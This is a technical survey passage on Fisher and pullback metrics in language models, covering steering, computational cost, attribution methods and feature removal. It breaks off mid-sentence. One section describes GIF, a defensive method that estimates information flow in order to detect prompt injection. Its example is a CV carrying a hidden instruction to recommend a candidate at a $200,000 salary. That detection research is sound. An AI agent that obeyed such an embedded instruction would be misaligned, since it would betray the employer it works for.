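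Distances along the two curves were strongly correlated, at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between centroids correlated with distances along the prediction curve at 0.36 to 0.89. The high correlations between the two curves are partly to be expected, because both curves pass through the answers in an order that the researchers supplied. Any two curves that pass through the same points in the same order at fairly even intervals will have highly correlated distances.

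#### Grids and a simulated car

The same method worked for concepts with two dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the nodes of a 5 × 5 grid or a 9 × 9 cylinder and prompted a model with random walks between neighbouring nodes. They then fitted a surface, instead of a curve, to the hidden states. In the grid examples they present, moving along one dimension of the surface changed the predicted position along that dimension and had little effect on the other. Distances along the surface had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between predictions, while straight-line distances had correlations of 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. Since the model learned these arrangements from the prompt, it cannot simply have memorized the structure from its training data.

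They also trained a small video model to predict a car's movement in a valley. Halfway along a straight line between two internal states, the model produced a car that was blurred or whose position was unclear, but following the fitted curve moved the car smoothly uphill. These images are better evidence than the experiment's correlation of 0.99 between distances, because the "predictions" of the car's position were calculated from distances between internal states and position averages, so some agreement was built in.

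#### Density and output metrics

Wurgaft and colleagues describe their paths as geodesics under different metrics. Straight lines correspond to the identity matrix. For the curved paths they propose

$$G_E(h) = \big(\alpha e^{-E(h)} + \beta\big)^{-1} I$$

where $e^{-E(h)}$ is large in regions where the model's hidden states are common, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Movement through rare states is long under this metric, and movement through common ones is short. It is a different kind of metric from the pullback $G$. At any one state it treats all directions equally, and it depends on which hidden states occur rather than on what they do to the output.

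The third metric pulls distances between predictions back to the hidden states, with a small multiple of the identity added. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that it gives approximately the same paths as the density metric. This depends on defining the metric to measure distance only along the fitted curve of predictions.

Without that restriction, the shortest path is usually different. If the predictions for different days barely overlap, the Fisher–Rao distance between any two days is close to $\pi$. Going from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday then has a length of about $3\pi$, while moving probability directly from Monday to Thursday has a length of about $\pi$. A geodesic of the full KL metric would take the direct route if the model could produce the intermediate predictions. The path therefore follows the order of the week because it stays near the model's usual states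 and predictions, which the KL metric does not require.

### Learning the metric from outputs

Before fitting these curves, the researchers must label each prompt with its answer, put the answers in order and decide whether the curve closes into a loop. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* avoids these steps by training an autoencoder, using the same four tasks and the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

The encoder converts each hidden state into a short code. Training makes the Euclidean distance between two codes match the Hellinger distance between the model's predictions for the answer tokens. The steering path is a straight line between codes, and a decoder turns the points on it back into hidden states. The training set for each task has a few hundred distinct facts with about 21 phrasings of each. The method doesn't require labels for individual prompts, but it does require a list of answer tokens,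 so the concept must be one that such a list can describe.

If $J_\varphi$ is the Jacobian of the encoder, the learned metric is $J_\varphi^\top J_\varphi$ plus a small multiple of the identity. The paper presents it as a substitute for the pullback through the network that takes less compute, and acknowledges that the two may differ along a path. Compressing the directions that lead out of the region of usual states makes them short under this metric, although the paper claims that such compression makes paths out of the region long. The decoder keeps the paths near the usual states, because it has learned to reproduce states of that kind.

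At the end of the learned paths, the target answer was 1.4 to 5.7 times as probable as under the better of the two baselines, straight lines and labelled curves. Predictions along the learned paths also stayed closer to the usual ones than those along the baselines for weekdays (by a factor of 12) and months (by a factor of 2.4), but strayed further for the 22 letters and 91 ages.

The choice of distance may contribute to the losses on longer lists. The Hellinger distance reaches its maximum of one when two predictions have no outcomes in common. If the predictions for ages 20, 30 and 80 do not overlap, all three are equally far apart, so their order cannot be determined from the distances between them. The method can recover the order only through neighbouring answers whose predictions overlap.

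The gains also depended on the encoder's input, appearing when it received all 4,096 coordinates of the hidden state but not in tests with only the 64 directions of greatest variation. Directions along which the hidden states vary little can still strongly affect the output, and keeping only the main directions may discard them.

Both methods have so far dealt with concepts whose values appear directly as the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as untested. A sycophantic reply has no fixed list of answer tokens, and the sycophancy may become apparent only over several sentences, so a curve fitted to next-token predictions could miss it.

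## How is the metric computed, and at what cost?

A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so the metric $G$ at that state is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which takes up 67 MB in single precision. Computing the matrix is much harder than storing it, because each of the 4,096 columns of the Jacobian $J$ requires a separate pass through the layers between $h$ and $\lambda$, and summing $H$ over the vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens takes about two trillion multiplications. The result is valid only at that hidden state, so a steering method that moves the state in 30 steps and rebuilds $J$ each time needs over 120,000 passes per prompt.

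Most applications don't need the whole matrix. A natural-gradient step needs only the vector $\delta$ that solves $(G + \alpha I)\,\delta = q$, where $q$ is the gradient of the objective and $\alpha$ is the damping strength. One can find $\delta$ by multiplying $G$ by a series of vectors, without constructing $G$ or $J$.

### Multiplying by G without building it

The algorithm starts with a vector $v$ and works as follows:

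1. Compute $u = Jv$, the first-order change in $\lambda$ for a step $v$. This is a Jacobian-vector product. Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes it in one pass through the later layers, carrying the derivative along with the ordinary values.
2. Compute $Hu$ from the probabilities and unembedding vectors. The logit of token $y$ changes by $z_y = u^\top w_y$. Subtract the average change $\bar z = \sum_y p(y) z_y$, then add up the unembedding vectors with these weights: $Hu = \sum_y p(y)(z_y - \bar z)\,w_y$.
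3. Compute $J^\top(Hu)$, a vector-Jacobian product. Ordinary backpropagation does this in one backward pass, by holding $Hu$ constant and differentiating $(Hu)^\top f(h)$ with respect to $h$. The result is $Gv$.
4. Add $\alpha v$ and hand the result to a conjugate-gradient solver, which improves its estimate of $\delta$ and chooses the next $v$. Repeat until the residual, $q - (G + \alpha I)\,\delta$, is small enough.

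For $v = (1, 0)$ at the earlier layer of the three-token model, step 1 gives (2, 0). The three logits therefore change by 2, 0 and 0, and their probability-weighted average change is 1.4. Subtracting this average from each change and multiplying by the token's probability gives weights of 0.42, −0.28 and −0.14. The weighted sum of the unembedding vectors is (0.42, −0.28), which step 3 turns into (0.84, −0.14), the first column of $G$.

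Conjugate gradients chooses each new direction so that moving along it doesn't undo earlier progress. Suppose we want to raise the log-odds of the second token against the third, which gives $q = (0, 0.5)$. Without damping, the first iteration produces (0, 12.5) and the second produces (5, 30), the exact solution. Scaling this solution to raise the log-odds by 0.1 gives a step of (0.033, 0.2).

With 4,096 coordinates the exact solution could take thousands of iterations, but a good approximation takes far fewer. Picozzi gives a worst-case limit of 85 iterations if the damping is 1% of the largest eigenvalue and the residual must shrink to a millionth of its original size. The textbook bound for conjugate gradients reproduces this number. If $\kappa$ is the condition number of the damped matrix and $r_n$ the residual after $n$ iterations, then

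$$\frac{\|r_n\|}{\|q\|} \le 2\sqrt{\kappa}\left(\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}-1}{\sqrt{\kappa}+1}\right)^n$$

With 1% damping, $\kappa$ is at most 101, whatever the smallest eigenvalue of $G$, and the right-hand side falls below one millionth at $n = 85$ iterations. With 0.1% damping, this takes 285 iterations. These limits on the number of iterations assume exact arithmetic and apply to models of any width, although each iteration takes longer in a larger model.

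Park and colleagues work at the final layer, where $J$ is the identity, so they need only steps 2 and 4. They find that 20 iterations are enough. At 1% damping, the bound would guarantee only that 20 iterations reduce the residual to 37% of its original size, but conjugate gradients converges faster than the bound when a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are close together.

### Keeping only the likely tokens

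Step 2 uses every token in the vocabulary, but all three groups have a version that keeps only the most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Park and colleagues keep 20,000 of 262,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues keep 1,000 in their 8-billion-parameter models and 5,000 in GPT-2 Small, so their "exact" results for GPT-2 Small use an exact Jacobian but a shortened vocabulary.

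If the kept tokens have a total probability of $m$, the full metric splits into three parts:

$$H = m\,H_{\text{kept}} + (1-m)\,H_{\text{rest}} + m(1-m)\,(\bar w_{\text{kept}} - \bar w_{\text{rest}})(\bar w_{\text{kept}} - \bar w_{\text{rest}})^\top$$

The shortcut uses only $H_{\text{kept}}$. It slightly overstates the divergence caused by moving probability among the kept tokens and ignores any movement between them and the rest. In the three-token model, dropping the third token keeps 90% of the probability. The predicted divergence for the final-layer step (0.1, −0.1) rises only from 0.00325 to 0.0035 nats. But the step (0.1, 0.1), which takes probability from the third token, has zero length under $H_{\text{kept}}$, although its actual divergence is 0.00045 nats. A natural-gradient solver favours directions with low predicted divergence, so this kind of error can affect which step it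 chooses.

The example's 90% is also realistic, since it matches the average share held by the 512 tokens in Picozzi's spectral measurements. None of his contexts reached 99% with 512 tokens, and 94% of them still fell short with 1,024. Wang and colleagues state that 1,000 tokens carry almost all of the metric's weight in their models, but they used only positions where the top three tokens had a combined probability of at least 70%. Those contexts are unusually predictable, so 1,000 tokens may be too few for ordinary text.

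Park and colleagues measured the error along a steering path as the Frobenius norm of the difference between the shortened and full matrices. They found it very small at 20,000 tokens. This norm mainly reflects the large eigenvalues, so it is less sensitive to errors in directions where the metric is small.

At earlier layers, the shortcut saves relatively little computation. With Llama-3-8B's full vocabulary, step 2 takes about a billion multiplications, while passing a single token through half the layers takes about 3.5 billion. Picozzi's conjugate-gradient version keeps the full vocabulary.

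**The Woodbury identity.** A short token list also permits a direct solution without conjugate gradients. Picozzi writes the shortened metric as $H \approx BB^\top$, where $B$ has one column per kept token, and computes $V = J^\top B$ with one backward pass per column. The Woodbury identity then gives

$$(VV^\top + \alpha I)^{-1} q = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(q - V\,(\alpha I + V^\top V)^{-1}\,V^\top q\Big)$$

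With 512 tokens, the matrix to invert is 512 × 512 instead of 4,096 × 4,096. The identity is exact, so the only new error comes from the missing tokens. The 512 backward passes are more than conjugate gradients would usually need for one solve, but they are needed only once per hidden state. Once $V$ is available, solving the system for a different objective or damping strength requires no further passes.

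### Keeping only the strong directions

Wang and colleagues use a randomised decomposition to find the leading eigenvectors of $G$, the directions in which it is largest. They multiply $G$ by 70 random vectors. Each product lies closer to the leading eigenvectors than the original vector did, because $G$ stretches those components most. They then construct 70 perpendicular directions that span the products, multiply $G$ by each, and diagonalise the resulting 70 × 70 matrix. They keep the 50 leading eigenvectors and solve the damped system within their span.

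This approximates large eigenvalues well, but a natural-gradient step often depends on the small ones. The best step for the objective above, raising the second token against the third, has a squared length of 0.00067. If we keep only the larger of the two eigenvalues, the step must follow its eigenvector. Raising the log-odds by the same 0.1 then takes a step of (−1.18, 0.2), whose squared length is 1.23, about 1,800 times as large, because the objective lies almost entirely along the direction we dropped. For the first token's log-odds, the same approximation barely lengthens the step.

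Wang and colleagues justify a rank of 50 by arguing that it exceeds the effective rank at every layer they measured. In GPT-2 Small, however, the median effective rank is above 100 at layers 9 and 11, and in the 8-billion-parameter models the measured effective rank could not exceed 50 because the measurement was limited to a 50-direction subspace.

They also change the solution before applying it, because a solved direction with only a small component along $q$ would need an impractically long step to reach the target. They fix that component at 0.5 of the step's length in the larger models and 0.3 in GPT-2 Small, and use the solution only for the part perpendicular to $q$. This ensures progress towards the target, but the applied step is generally no longer the one with the least predicted divergence, even when the solve is accurate.

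### Finite differences and a fixed Jacobian

Forward-mode differentiation conflicts with the fast attention and normalisation code that Wang and colleagues use for large models. They estimate $Jv$ from two ordinary forward passes instead:

$$Jv \approx \frac{f(h + \varepsilon v) - f(h - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-4}$$

Taking a step in both directions cancels the second-order term, leaving an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Rounding adds an error that grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Near 10, single-precision numbers are about a millionth apart, and dividing by $2\varepsilon$ can turn that gap into an error of 0.005. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for large models, neighbouring numbers near 10 are 0.06 apart, so the method would fail. Wang and colleagues report that repeated runs agree to machine precision. This agreement rules out random variation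 but not rounding errors, which are the same in every run.

They reduce computation most by computing the decomposition once, at the starting state, and keeping $J$ fixed for all 30 steering steps while updating only $H$ and $q$. This ignores changes in how the later layers respond as the state moves. For example, if those layers turn a step of $x$ into a change of $2x + 0.27x^2$, the slope rises from 2 at $x = 0$ to 2.54 at $x = 1$, and a fixed Jacobian underestimates squared lengths at $x = 1$ by 38%.

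Wang and colleagues report that recomputing $J$ at every step took about 30 times as much computation as reusing an old $J$ and was less accurate. An exact Jacobian at the current state describes small steps from that state better than an old one does, so the loss of accuracy suggests that their estimates of $J$ are noisy. In GPT-2 Small, they recompute the Jacobian exactly at each step.

### Damping

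Damping makes the system solvable and limits the number of iterations, but it changes the solution. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$, the damped solution is $\mu/(\mu + \alpha)$ times the exact one. If $\alpha$ is 1% of the largest eigenvalue, this factor is 99% along the eigenvector with that eigenvalue, 50% where $\mu = \alpha$, and 9% where $\mu$ is a tenth of $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues prove that the total error is at most $\frac{\alpha}{m(m+\alpha)}\|q\|$, where $m$ is now the smallest positive eigenvalue.

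As the damping $\alpha$ grows, the direction of the solution approaches $q$, the Euclidean choice. In the example, damping at 1% of the largest eigenvalue leaves the step close to (0.033, 0.2). Damping equal to the largest eigenvalue changes the step to (0.016, 0.2) and raises its squared length from 0.00067 to 0.00091. The Euclidean step, (0, 0.2), has a squared length of 0.0016.

The three groups set the strength differently:

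- Picozzi typically uses 1% of the largest eigenvalue, which he estimates by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $G$.
- Wang and colleagues use the median positive eigenvalue. In GPT-2 Small the median comes from up to 768 eigenvalues and is probably less than a millionth of the largest. In the bigger models it comes from the 50 retained ones, so the same rule produces much stronger damping relative to the largest eigenvalue.
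- Park and colleagues use a fixed value of 0.005, which they tuned.

The first two rules adapt to a change in the hidden state's units, but not to new coordinates that stretch some directions more than others. A fixed value also becomes larger relative to the largest eigenvalue as predictions become more confident. At the final layer of the three-token model, 0.005 is 1.5% of that eigenvalue when the top token's probability is 70%, and 19% when the probability is 98%.

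Park and colleagues find that damping has a benefit. Suppose the concept is male versus female, and the model gives probability only to "father" and "uncle". $H$ then assigns almost no length to the direction from "father" to "mother", and the undamped equation has no usable solution. The damped step first spreads probability over more tokens, which makes the concept direction measurable again. In their experiments, the first few steps in dual coordinates aligned poorly with the probe, but alignment improved as steering progressed.

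### Reported costs

The table counts passes through the layers between the steered state and the output. The counts for Picozzi's methods follow from his iteration limit and a list of 512 tokens.

| Method | Largest model | Main approximations | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering vector | any | Euclidean metric | One per example, once |
| Park and colleagues, final layer | 4 billion | 20,000 tokens | None; 20 solver iterations per step |
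| Picozzi, conjugate gradients | 2.8 billion on GPU | Damping | At most 170 per solve |
| Picozzi, Woodbury | 2.8 billion on GPU | 512 tokens, damping | 512 per hidden state |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 billion | 1,000 tokens, rank 50, fixed Jacobian, damping | About 480 per prompt |

According to Park and colleagues, a step at the final layer takes on the order of $nkd$ operations, where $n$ is the number of solver iterations, $k$ the number of tokens and $d$ the number of coordinates. Building and inverting $H$ would take on the order of $kd^2 + d^3$, about a hundred times as many for their model. With 20,000 tokens, one step takes roughly two billion multiplications, about half of what a 4-billion-parameter model needs to process a token.

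Wang and colleagues estimate that their decomposition takes about 280 forward-pass equivalents, but this counts only the forward passes. The decomposition multiplies $G$ by 140 vectors, and each product takes two forward passes and one backward pass, for a total of 420. The 30 steering steps add about 60. Computing all of $J$ once would take 4,096 passes, so the decomposition reduces the computation by a factor of about ten, and holding the Jacobian fixed reduces it by up to another factor of thirty.

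The experiments averaged 86 seconds of computing time per case for Llama-3-8B, 123 for Qwen3-8B and 188 for GPT-2 Small, where a case is one prompt at one layer. GPT-2 Small is the smallest model but took the longest, which is consistent with the repeated computation of exact Jacobians for it. These averages are only a rough guide to the method's computing time, since the experiments also ran several other steering methods on the same cases.

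An ordinary steering vector takes far less computation. Computing one from 100 examples on each side of the contrast takes 200 forward passes, and applying it adds a vector of 4,096 numbers to the hidden state at each token. The metric-based method takes 480 passes to change a single next-token prediction, so repeating this at every token of a 200-word reply would take around 100,000 passes or more. Picozzi avoids this in some experiments by computing one update and reusing it on other prompts.

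Memory also limits model size. Wang and colleagues needed 16 GB for GPT-2 Small and give 48 GB as the practical minimum for their larger models. Picozzi ran most of his GPU work on a 32 GB card. At 6.9 billion parameters, where the weights alone take 28 GB in single precision, he measured spectra and moved the pullback calculations partly or wholly to the CPU.

None of the three papers tests a model with more than 8 billion parameters. At 8 billion, the evidence for earlier layers depends on Wang and colleagues' combination of approximations. When they describe these approximations, they don't compare the rank-50 solve with the exact one in GPT-2 Small, where both are feasible. That comparison would show how much accuracy the approximations lose.

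## How is the metric used for attribution?

Attribution methods estimate how much a prediction depends on each factor that contributed to it, such as a prompt token or a feature active in a hidden state. Gradient-based methods usually explain the logit of one chosen token. They calculate how fast that logit changes as each prompt token's input vector changes, and rank the prompt tokens accordingly.

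Attribution based on a single logit can miss much of what happens to the prediction. In the three-token model with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, suppose that a small change in prompt token A moves $\lambda$ along (1, 1), while an equal change in prompt token B moves it along (0, 1). The logit of the most likely output token is the first coordinate of $\lambda$, so it depends only on A, and B gets a score of zero. But the squared length under $H$ is 0.16 for B's direction and only 0.09 for A's. B also has twice as much effect as A on the probability of the most likely token, because raising the second token's logit takes probability from the first. The gradient of that token's log-probability would capture this effect, but it would still explain only one output token.

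To explain the whole output distribution, one can measure the KL divergence that a change in each prompt token causes. This divergence has no first-order term, so the tokens are first distinguished by the second-order term, which the pullback metric gives.

### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues compute all their scores with one formula. If $J_t$ is the Jacobian from the input vector of prompt token $t$ to $\lambda$, the token's influence is

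$$\|r^\top J_t\|$$

where $r$ is a chosen direction in the space of final representations. This is the fastest rate at which changing the token's vector can move $\lambda$ along $r$. A single backward pass gives the scores of all prompt tokens, by differentiating $r^\top\lambda$ with $r$ held constant. The three "Scopes" differ only in $r$:

- Semantic Scope uses the unembedding vector of a chosen output token, so it explains that token's logit.
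- Fisher Scope uses $u_1$, the leading eigenvector of $H$.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of $\lambda$ itself, so it explains the length of $\lambda$.

Fisher Scope is a shortcut for the trace of the pulled-back metric, which is proportional to the average divergence from small random changes in a token's vector. With eigenvalues $\mu_k$ and eigenvectors $u_k$ of $H$,

$$\mathrm{tr}(J_t^\top H J_t) = \sum_k \mu_k \,\|u_k^\top J_t\|^2$$

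Fisher Scope keeps only the first term and drops $\mu_1$, which is the same for every prompt token. Finding $u_1$ takes no extra pass through the network, because $H$ depends only on the probabilities and unembedding vectors.

In the example above, the leading eigenvector accounts for 88% of the trace of $H$. Fisher Scope scores A at 0.12 and B at 0.64, so it ranks them correctly but exaggerates the difference. If A moved $\lambda$ one and a half times as far, the full trace would rank A first (0.20 against 0.16), but Fisher Scope would still rank B first.

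In LLaMA-3.2 1B, the leading eigenvector accounts for only about 37% of the trace on average, and the first ten account for about 65%. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that increasing the number of eigenvectors from 1 to 256 improved their benchmark score only slightly and required 256 times as many backward passes.

These scores still depend on coordinates. They compare changes of equal Euclidean length in the space of token vectors, so stretching that space could change the ranking of the tokens. Fisher Scope, unlike the full trace, also depends on the coordinates of $\lambda$.

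#### Examples

Liu and colleagues used Semantic Scope to trace LLaMA's prediction that a person is "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". They present this as a sign of possible political bias.

Fisher Scope has been applied to a language model's translation of Dante's *Inferno*. When the model translated "mondo" as "world", most of the influence came from "mondo". For a phrase with no word-for-word equivalent, the model spread its probability over several possible wordings, and the influence came from several words of the Italian phrase. A logit-based score would have required choosing one of these wordings arbitrarily.

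A longer $\lambda$ makes the prediction sharper, so Temperature Scope scores each prompt token by its effect on the length of $\lambda$. Liu and colleagues prove that if the proportions between the logits stay fixed, this ranks tokens in the same order as their effect on the entropy of the prediction. A real change to a prompt token usually alters those proportions too, which the score does not measure. In models with RMS normalisation, such as LLaMA, the length of $\lambda$ varies only because the learned factors $\gamma$ differ between coordinates. If these factors were all equal, every token's score would be practically zero.

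Liu and colleagues used Temperature Scope on sequences of numbers. When LLaMA continued a chaotic series from a simple weather model, the most influential numbers came from earlier stretches that resembled the latest one. When it continued a random walk, recent numbers generally had more influence. In one comparison, Fisher Scope gave early numbers weaker scores than Temperature Scope did. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because $H$ covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that are not numbers. Computing $H$ for the number tokens alone could test this explanation.

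#### Evaluation

To check whether the scores identify tokens the model relies on, Liu and colleagues replaced the vectors of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of prompt tokens with zeros. They measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. A bigger fall means the scores ranked the tokens better. They tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, each on 1,000 LAMBADA passages and 1,000 German–English translations.

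The best Scope did significantly better than the best older gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Fisher Scope was the best Scope in six of these and Temperature Scope in four. Of the other two comparisons, one was inconclusive and Integrated Gradients, described below, won the other. The winning margins were modest, between 3% and 12% of the older method's score. Liu and colleagues chose the best Scope and the best older method using the same passages they then tested them on. This slightly favours the Scopes, because there were three Scopes to choose from and only two older methods.

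Fisher Scope and Semantic Scope differ only in $r$, so comparing them isolates the effect of explaining the whole distribution. Fisher Scope scored higher in all 12 combinations, though sometimes by only 0.01 on a score above 1. It did so even though the test measures the probability of the correct token, and only Semantic Scope takes that token as an input. Liu and colleagues infer that the tokens that move the whole distribution tend to be the ones the likely predictions depend on.

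The results also depend on how tokens are removed. When padding tokens were used instead of zeros, a Scope was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations, including the one where Integrated Gradients had scored best. In Gemma-3 1B, however, all the gradient methods scored about the same with padding tokens.

### Following a path of predictions

A local score can miss an essential input if the prediction is on a plateau. Integrated Gradients addresses this by summing the gradient of the target's logit along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image or a prompt of zero vectors, to the real input. The method needs a suitable baseline. In language models, Liu and colleagues found that prompts near the zero baseline produced large gradients on the earliest tokens, regardless of their meaning, which dominated the total.

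*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) replaces the baseline input with a baseline prediction, the uniform distribution over all classes. The method takes the shortest Fisher–Rao path from the model's prediction to the uniform distribution and divides it into equal steps. Starting from the original image, it searches for a sequence of images whose predictions follow these steps. Each search step solves the damped equation $(G + \alpha I)\,\delta = q$ by conjugate gradients, where $G$ is now the metric on the pixels and $q$ is the gradient of the mismatch with the next prediction on the path. The image then changes by a negative multiple of $\delta$. Limits on the predicted KL divergence and the Euclidean size keep each step small. Finally, the method adds up the gradients of the target's logit along the sequence.

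The attributions explain the difference in the target's logit between the original image and the image where the search ends. The prediction for that final image may not be exactly uniform.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten existing attribution methods on six ImageNet classifiers. One measure restores parts of a blurred image and checks whether the size of their attributions matches the change in the model's confidence. FRInGe had the best average on this measure for five of the six classifiers. A method that builds its path by blurring the image did best when the test considered mainly how the attributions ranked the pixels. The test also blurs images, which may favour that method.

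The Fisher metric is probably not the only reason for FRInGe's good results. The method also penalises jagged changes to the image, and it scored worse without this penalty. A faster version merges all classes except the target into one, which reduces the metric to rank one. On five of the six classifiers, this version did better than the full method on three of the four main measures and worse on the one described above, so keeping the other classes separate did not consistently help. Martino and Tschiatschek have not tested the method on language models, where the image smoothness penalty would need a replacement.

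### Bounding the flow of information

Attribution is also useful in security. An AI agent that reads a job applicant's CV may follow an instruction hidden in it. Older software tracks untrusted data by labelling it and passing the label on to everything computed from it. In a language model, every input token can affect every later output token, so this approach soon labels everything untrusted. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how many bits of information flow from each part of a prompt to the output.

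They imagine adding a little random noise to the vectors of a stretch of text and ask how much the output token reveals about that noise. The exact answer, the mutual information between the noise and the output, takes too much computation for a large model. They approximate the model by a simpler channel that multiplies its input by a matrix $A$ and adds Gaussian noise of unit variance. The Fisher information of such a channel is $A^\top A$. If $A^\top A$ equals the pullback metric $G$ on that stretch of text, and the noise added to the text has variance $\tau$, the mutual information in nats is

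$$\tfrac12 \log\det(I + \tau G) = \tfrac12 \sum_k \log(1 + \tau \mu_k)$$

where the $\mu_k$ are now the eigenvalues of $G$. For very small $\tau$ this is about $\tfrac12\tau\,\mathrm{tr}(G)$, so it ranks stretches of text by the same trace that Fisher Scope approximates. For larger $\tau$, the logarithm limits how much one very sensitive direction can add to the total.

In their example, a CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The estimate from this instruction to the agent's recommendation is 82 bits, compared with 27 bits from the employer's hiring criteria and 16 bits from the remaining text.

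Štorek and colleagues report that their method missed very few real cases (almost perfect recall) on three benchmarks of prompt injection and privacy leaks. A method can get high recall by flagging too much, so they also pass the flagged text to a small language model that decides whether the flow is a problem. This combination matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 judging without the flow estimates, at up to 81 times lower cost. Flow estimates from small models also carried over to models up to 200 times larger, which would help when the large model's gradients are unavailable.

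A computer-checked proof shows that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the estimate does not understate the true flow when the noise is small enough. The proof does not cover deleting or replacing an instruction, because that changes the token vectors much more. The evidence that the estimate is useful for real attacks comes from the benchmarks.

### Removing a feature

The metric also applies to internal features. A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by an activation. Removing a feature with direction $v$ and activation $a$ changes the hidden state by $\Delta h = -av$, so the predicted KL divergence is

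$$\tfrac12\,\Delta h^\top G\,\Delta h = \tfrac12\,a^2\, v^\top G v$$

At the earlier layer of the three-token model, removing a feature along (1, 0) with an activation of 0.1 gives an estimated KL divergence of 0.0042 nats. For a feature along (0, 1) with an activation of 0.4, the estimate is 0.0032 nats. The second feature is four times as active, but removing it changes the model's prediction less. The exact divergences are 0.0043 and 0.0031 nats.

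Picozzi tested this formula with one sparse autoencoder at layer 12 of Pythia-410M. He selected features on 18 groups of contexts and evaluated them on 18 other groups, where 57 of the features were active. Each of the 303 tests removed one feature in one context. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the true KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for activation alone.

Activation alone ranks the features fairly well, partly because the predicted effect of removing a feature includes the square of its activation. The correlation is almost perfect mainly because removing one feature usually changes the hidden state little enough for the quadratic formula to rank the effects correctly.

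The formula may not save computation. Predicting the divergence from removing one feature takes a Jacobian-vector product, while removing the feature and measuring the divergence exactly takes about one forward pass through the later layers. This autoencoder has at most 32 active features per token, so measuring them all directly takes at most about 32 passes.

#### Selectivity and size of effect

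Picozzi also tested how well the metric identifies features that affect a few chosen tokens without changing much else. He used the first set of contexts to choose the tokens and the direction in which each should move. If $q$ is the gradient of this objective, his selectivity score is

$$\frac{(q^\top \Delta h)^2}{\Delta h^\top G\,\Delta h} = \frac{(q^\top v)^2}{v^\top G v}$$

He compared it with attribution patching, which estimates the effect of removing a feature as $|a\,q^\top v|$. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with three measured outcomes.

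| Measured outcome | Selectivity score | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen tokens' share of the total probability change | 0.935 | 0.506 |
| Agreement with the expected directions of change | 0.746 | 0.354 |
| Size of the effect on the chosen tokens | 0.525 | 0.987 |

The formulas help explain this pattern. The activation cancels out of the selectivity score, so the score cannot reflect the size of a strongly active feature's effect. Attribution patching is proportional to the activation, which suits the third outcome but not a share. A stronger test of the metric would compare two ratios, for example by dividing attribution patching by an estimate of the total change that takes less compute. The evidence also comes from a single autoencoder in a small model.

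#### Training features on the output

Output-based measures can also determine which features an autoencoder learns. The usual training method minimises the squared Euclidean error of the reconstructed hidden state. In 2024 Dan Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end sparse dictionary learning, which, as Picozzi describes it, instead minimises the KL divergence between the model's original output and its output from the reconstructed state.

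For a small reconstruction error $e$, this divergence is about $\tfrac12\,e^\top G e$, so end-to-end training in effect weights errors by the pullback metric. At the earlier layer of the three-token model, it weights an error of (0.1, 0) 21 times as heavily as one of (0, 0.1), while ordinary training weights them equally. The weakness of end-to-end training is that the later layers may reach the same prediction from the reconstruction through different computations.

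Picozzi suggests a successor that would use $G$ directly to weight errors in sparse dictionaries and simplified replacement models, but he has not tested it. His dictionary-learning experiment uses a different matrix, computed from the feature activations.

### Sensitivity and explanation

A high score shows that the output responds to a token or feature, but not why. In the random-walk experiment, for example, Liu and colleagues found that some of the earliest tokens had high scores. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of transformers to attend to the first tokens regardless of content. The model does depend on these tokens, but their high scores are not evidence that it found useful information there.

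A feature may have a large predicted effect on the model's output without anyone knowing what the feature represents. Learning what it represents requires other evidence, such as which inputs activate it. A feature with a clear meaning may also have almost no effect on a particular prediction.

An experiment from the interpretability company Goodfire shows how identifying mechanisms by their output effects can go wrong. It concerns parameter decomposition, which breaks a network's weights into many simple pieces and then groups the pieces that work together. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, kept the pieces fixed and compared ten measures of their similarity. One was the cosine similarity of their output gradients under Fisher geometry, and another was coactivation, which measures whether two pieces matter on the same inputs. Mayner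 had registered the prediction that the Fisher measure would do better.

The main test used 20 published decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance, coactivation scored 0.992 and Fisher similarity scored −0.012. K-FAC, which approximates the Fisher matrix of the weights and also accounts for each layer's inputs, scored 0.248.

A likely reason is that two mechanisms can have the same effect on the output but respond to different inputs. Mayner constructed such cases, and coactivation scored 0.48 higher than Fisher similarity on them. In a separate set of 27 constructed decompositions, Fisher similarity scored 0.36 and coactivation about zero. However, coactivation had failed a basic check on those cases, so Mayner does not treat this result as showing that Fisher similarity outperforms a working alternative.

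Mayner also grouped the pieces of the weights in a 67-million-parameter language model, then measured how much the model's predictions changed when only some groups remained active. The Fisher groups again did worse than the coactivation groups. The model has no known mechanisms to recover, so this test measures how well the groups compress it. Mayner published the work as a web report, not a peer-reviewed paper. The results concern pieces of the weights, so they do not contradict Picozzi's predictions about what happens when a feature is missing from a hidden state.

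## Which direction should steering take?

Steering should change one concept and disturb the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. With a metric, we can solve for the step that changes the model's output least among all steps that change a concept probe by a given amount.

### The best small step

A concept probe $\beta$ reads the final representation, so a small step $\delta$ at an earlier hidden state changes its reading by about $\beta^\top J\delta$. With $q = J^\top\beta$ and a desired change of $\rho$, the problem is

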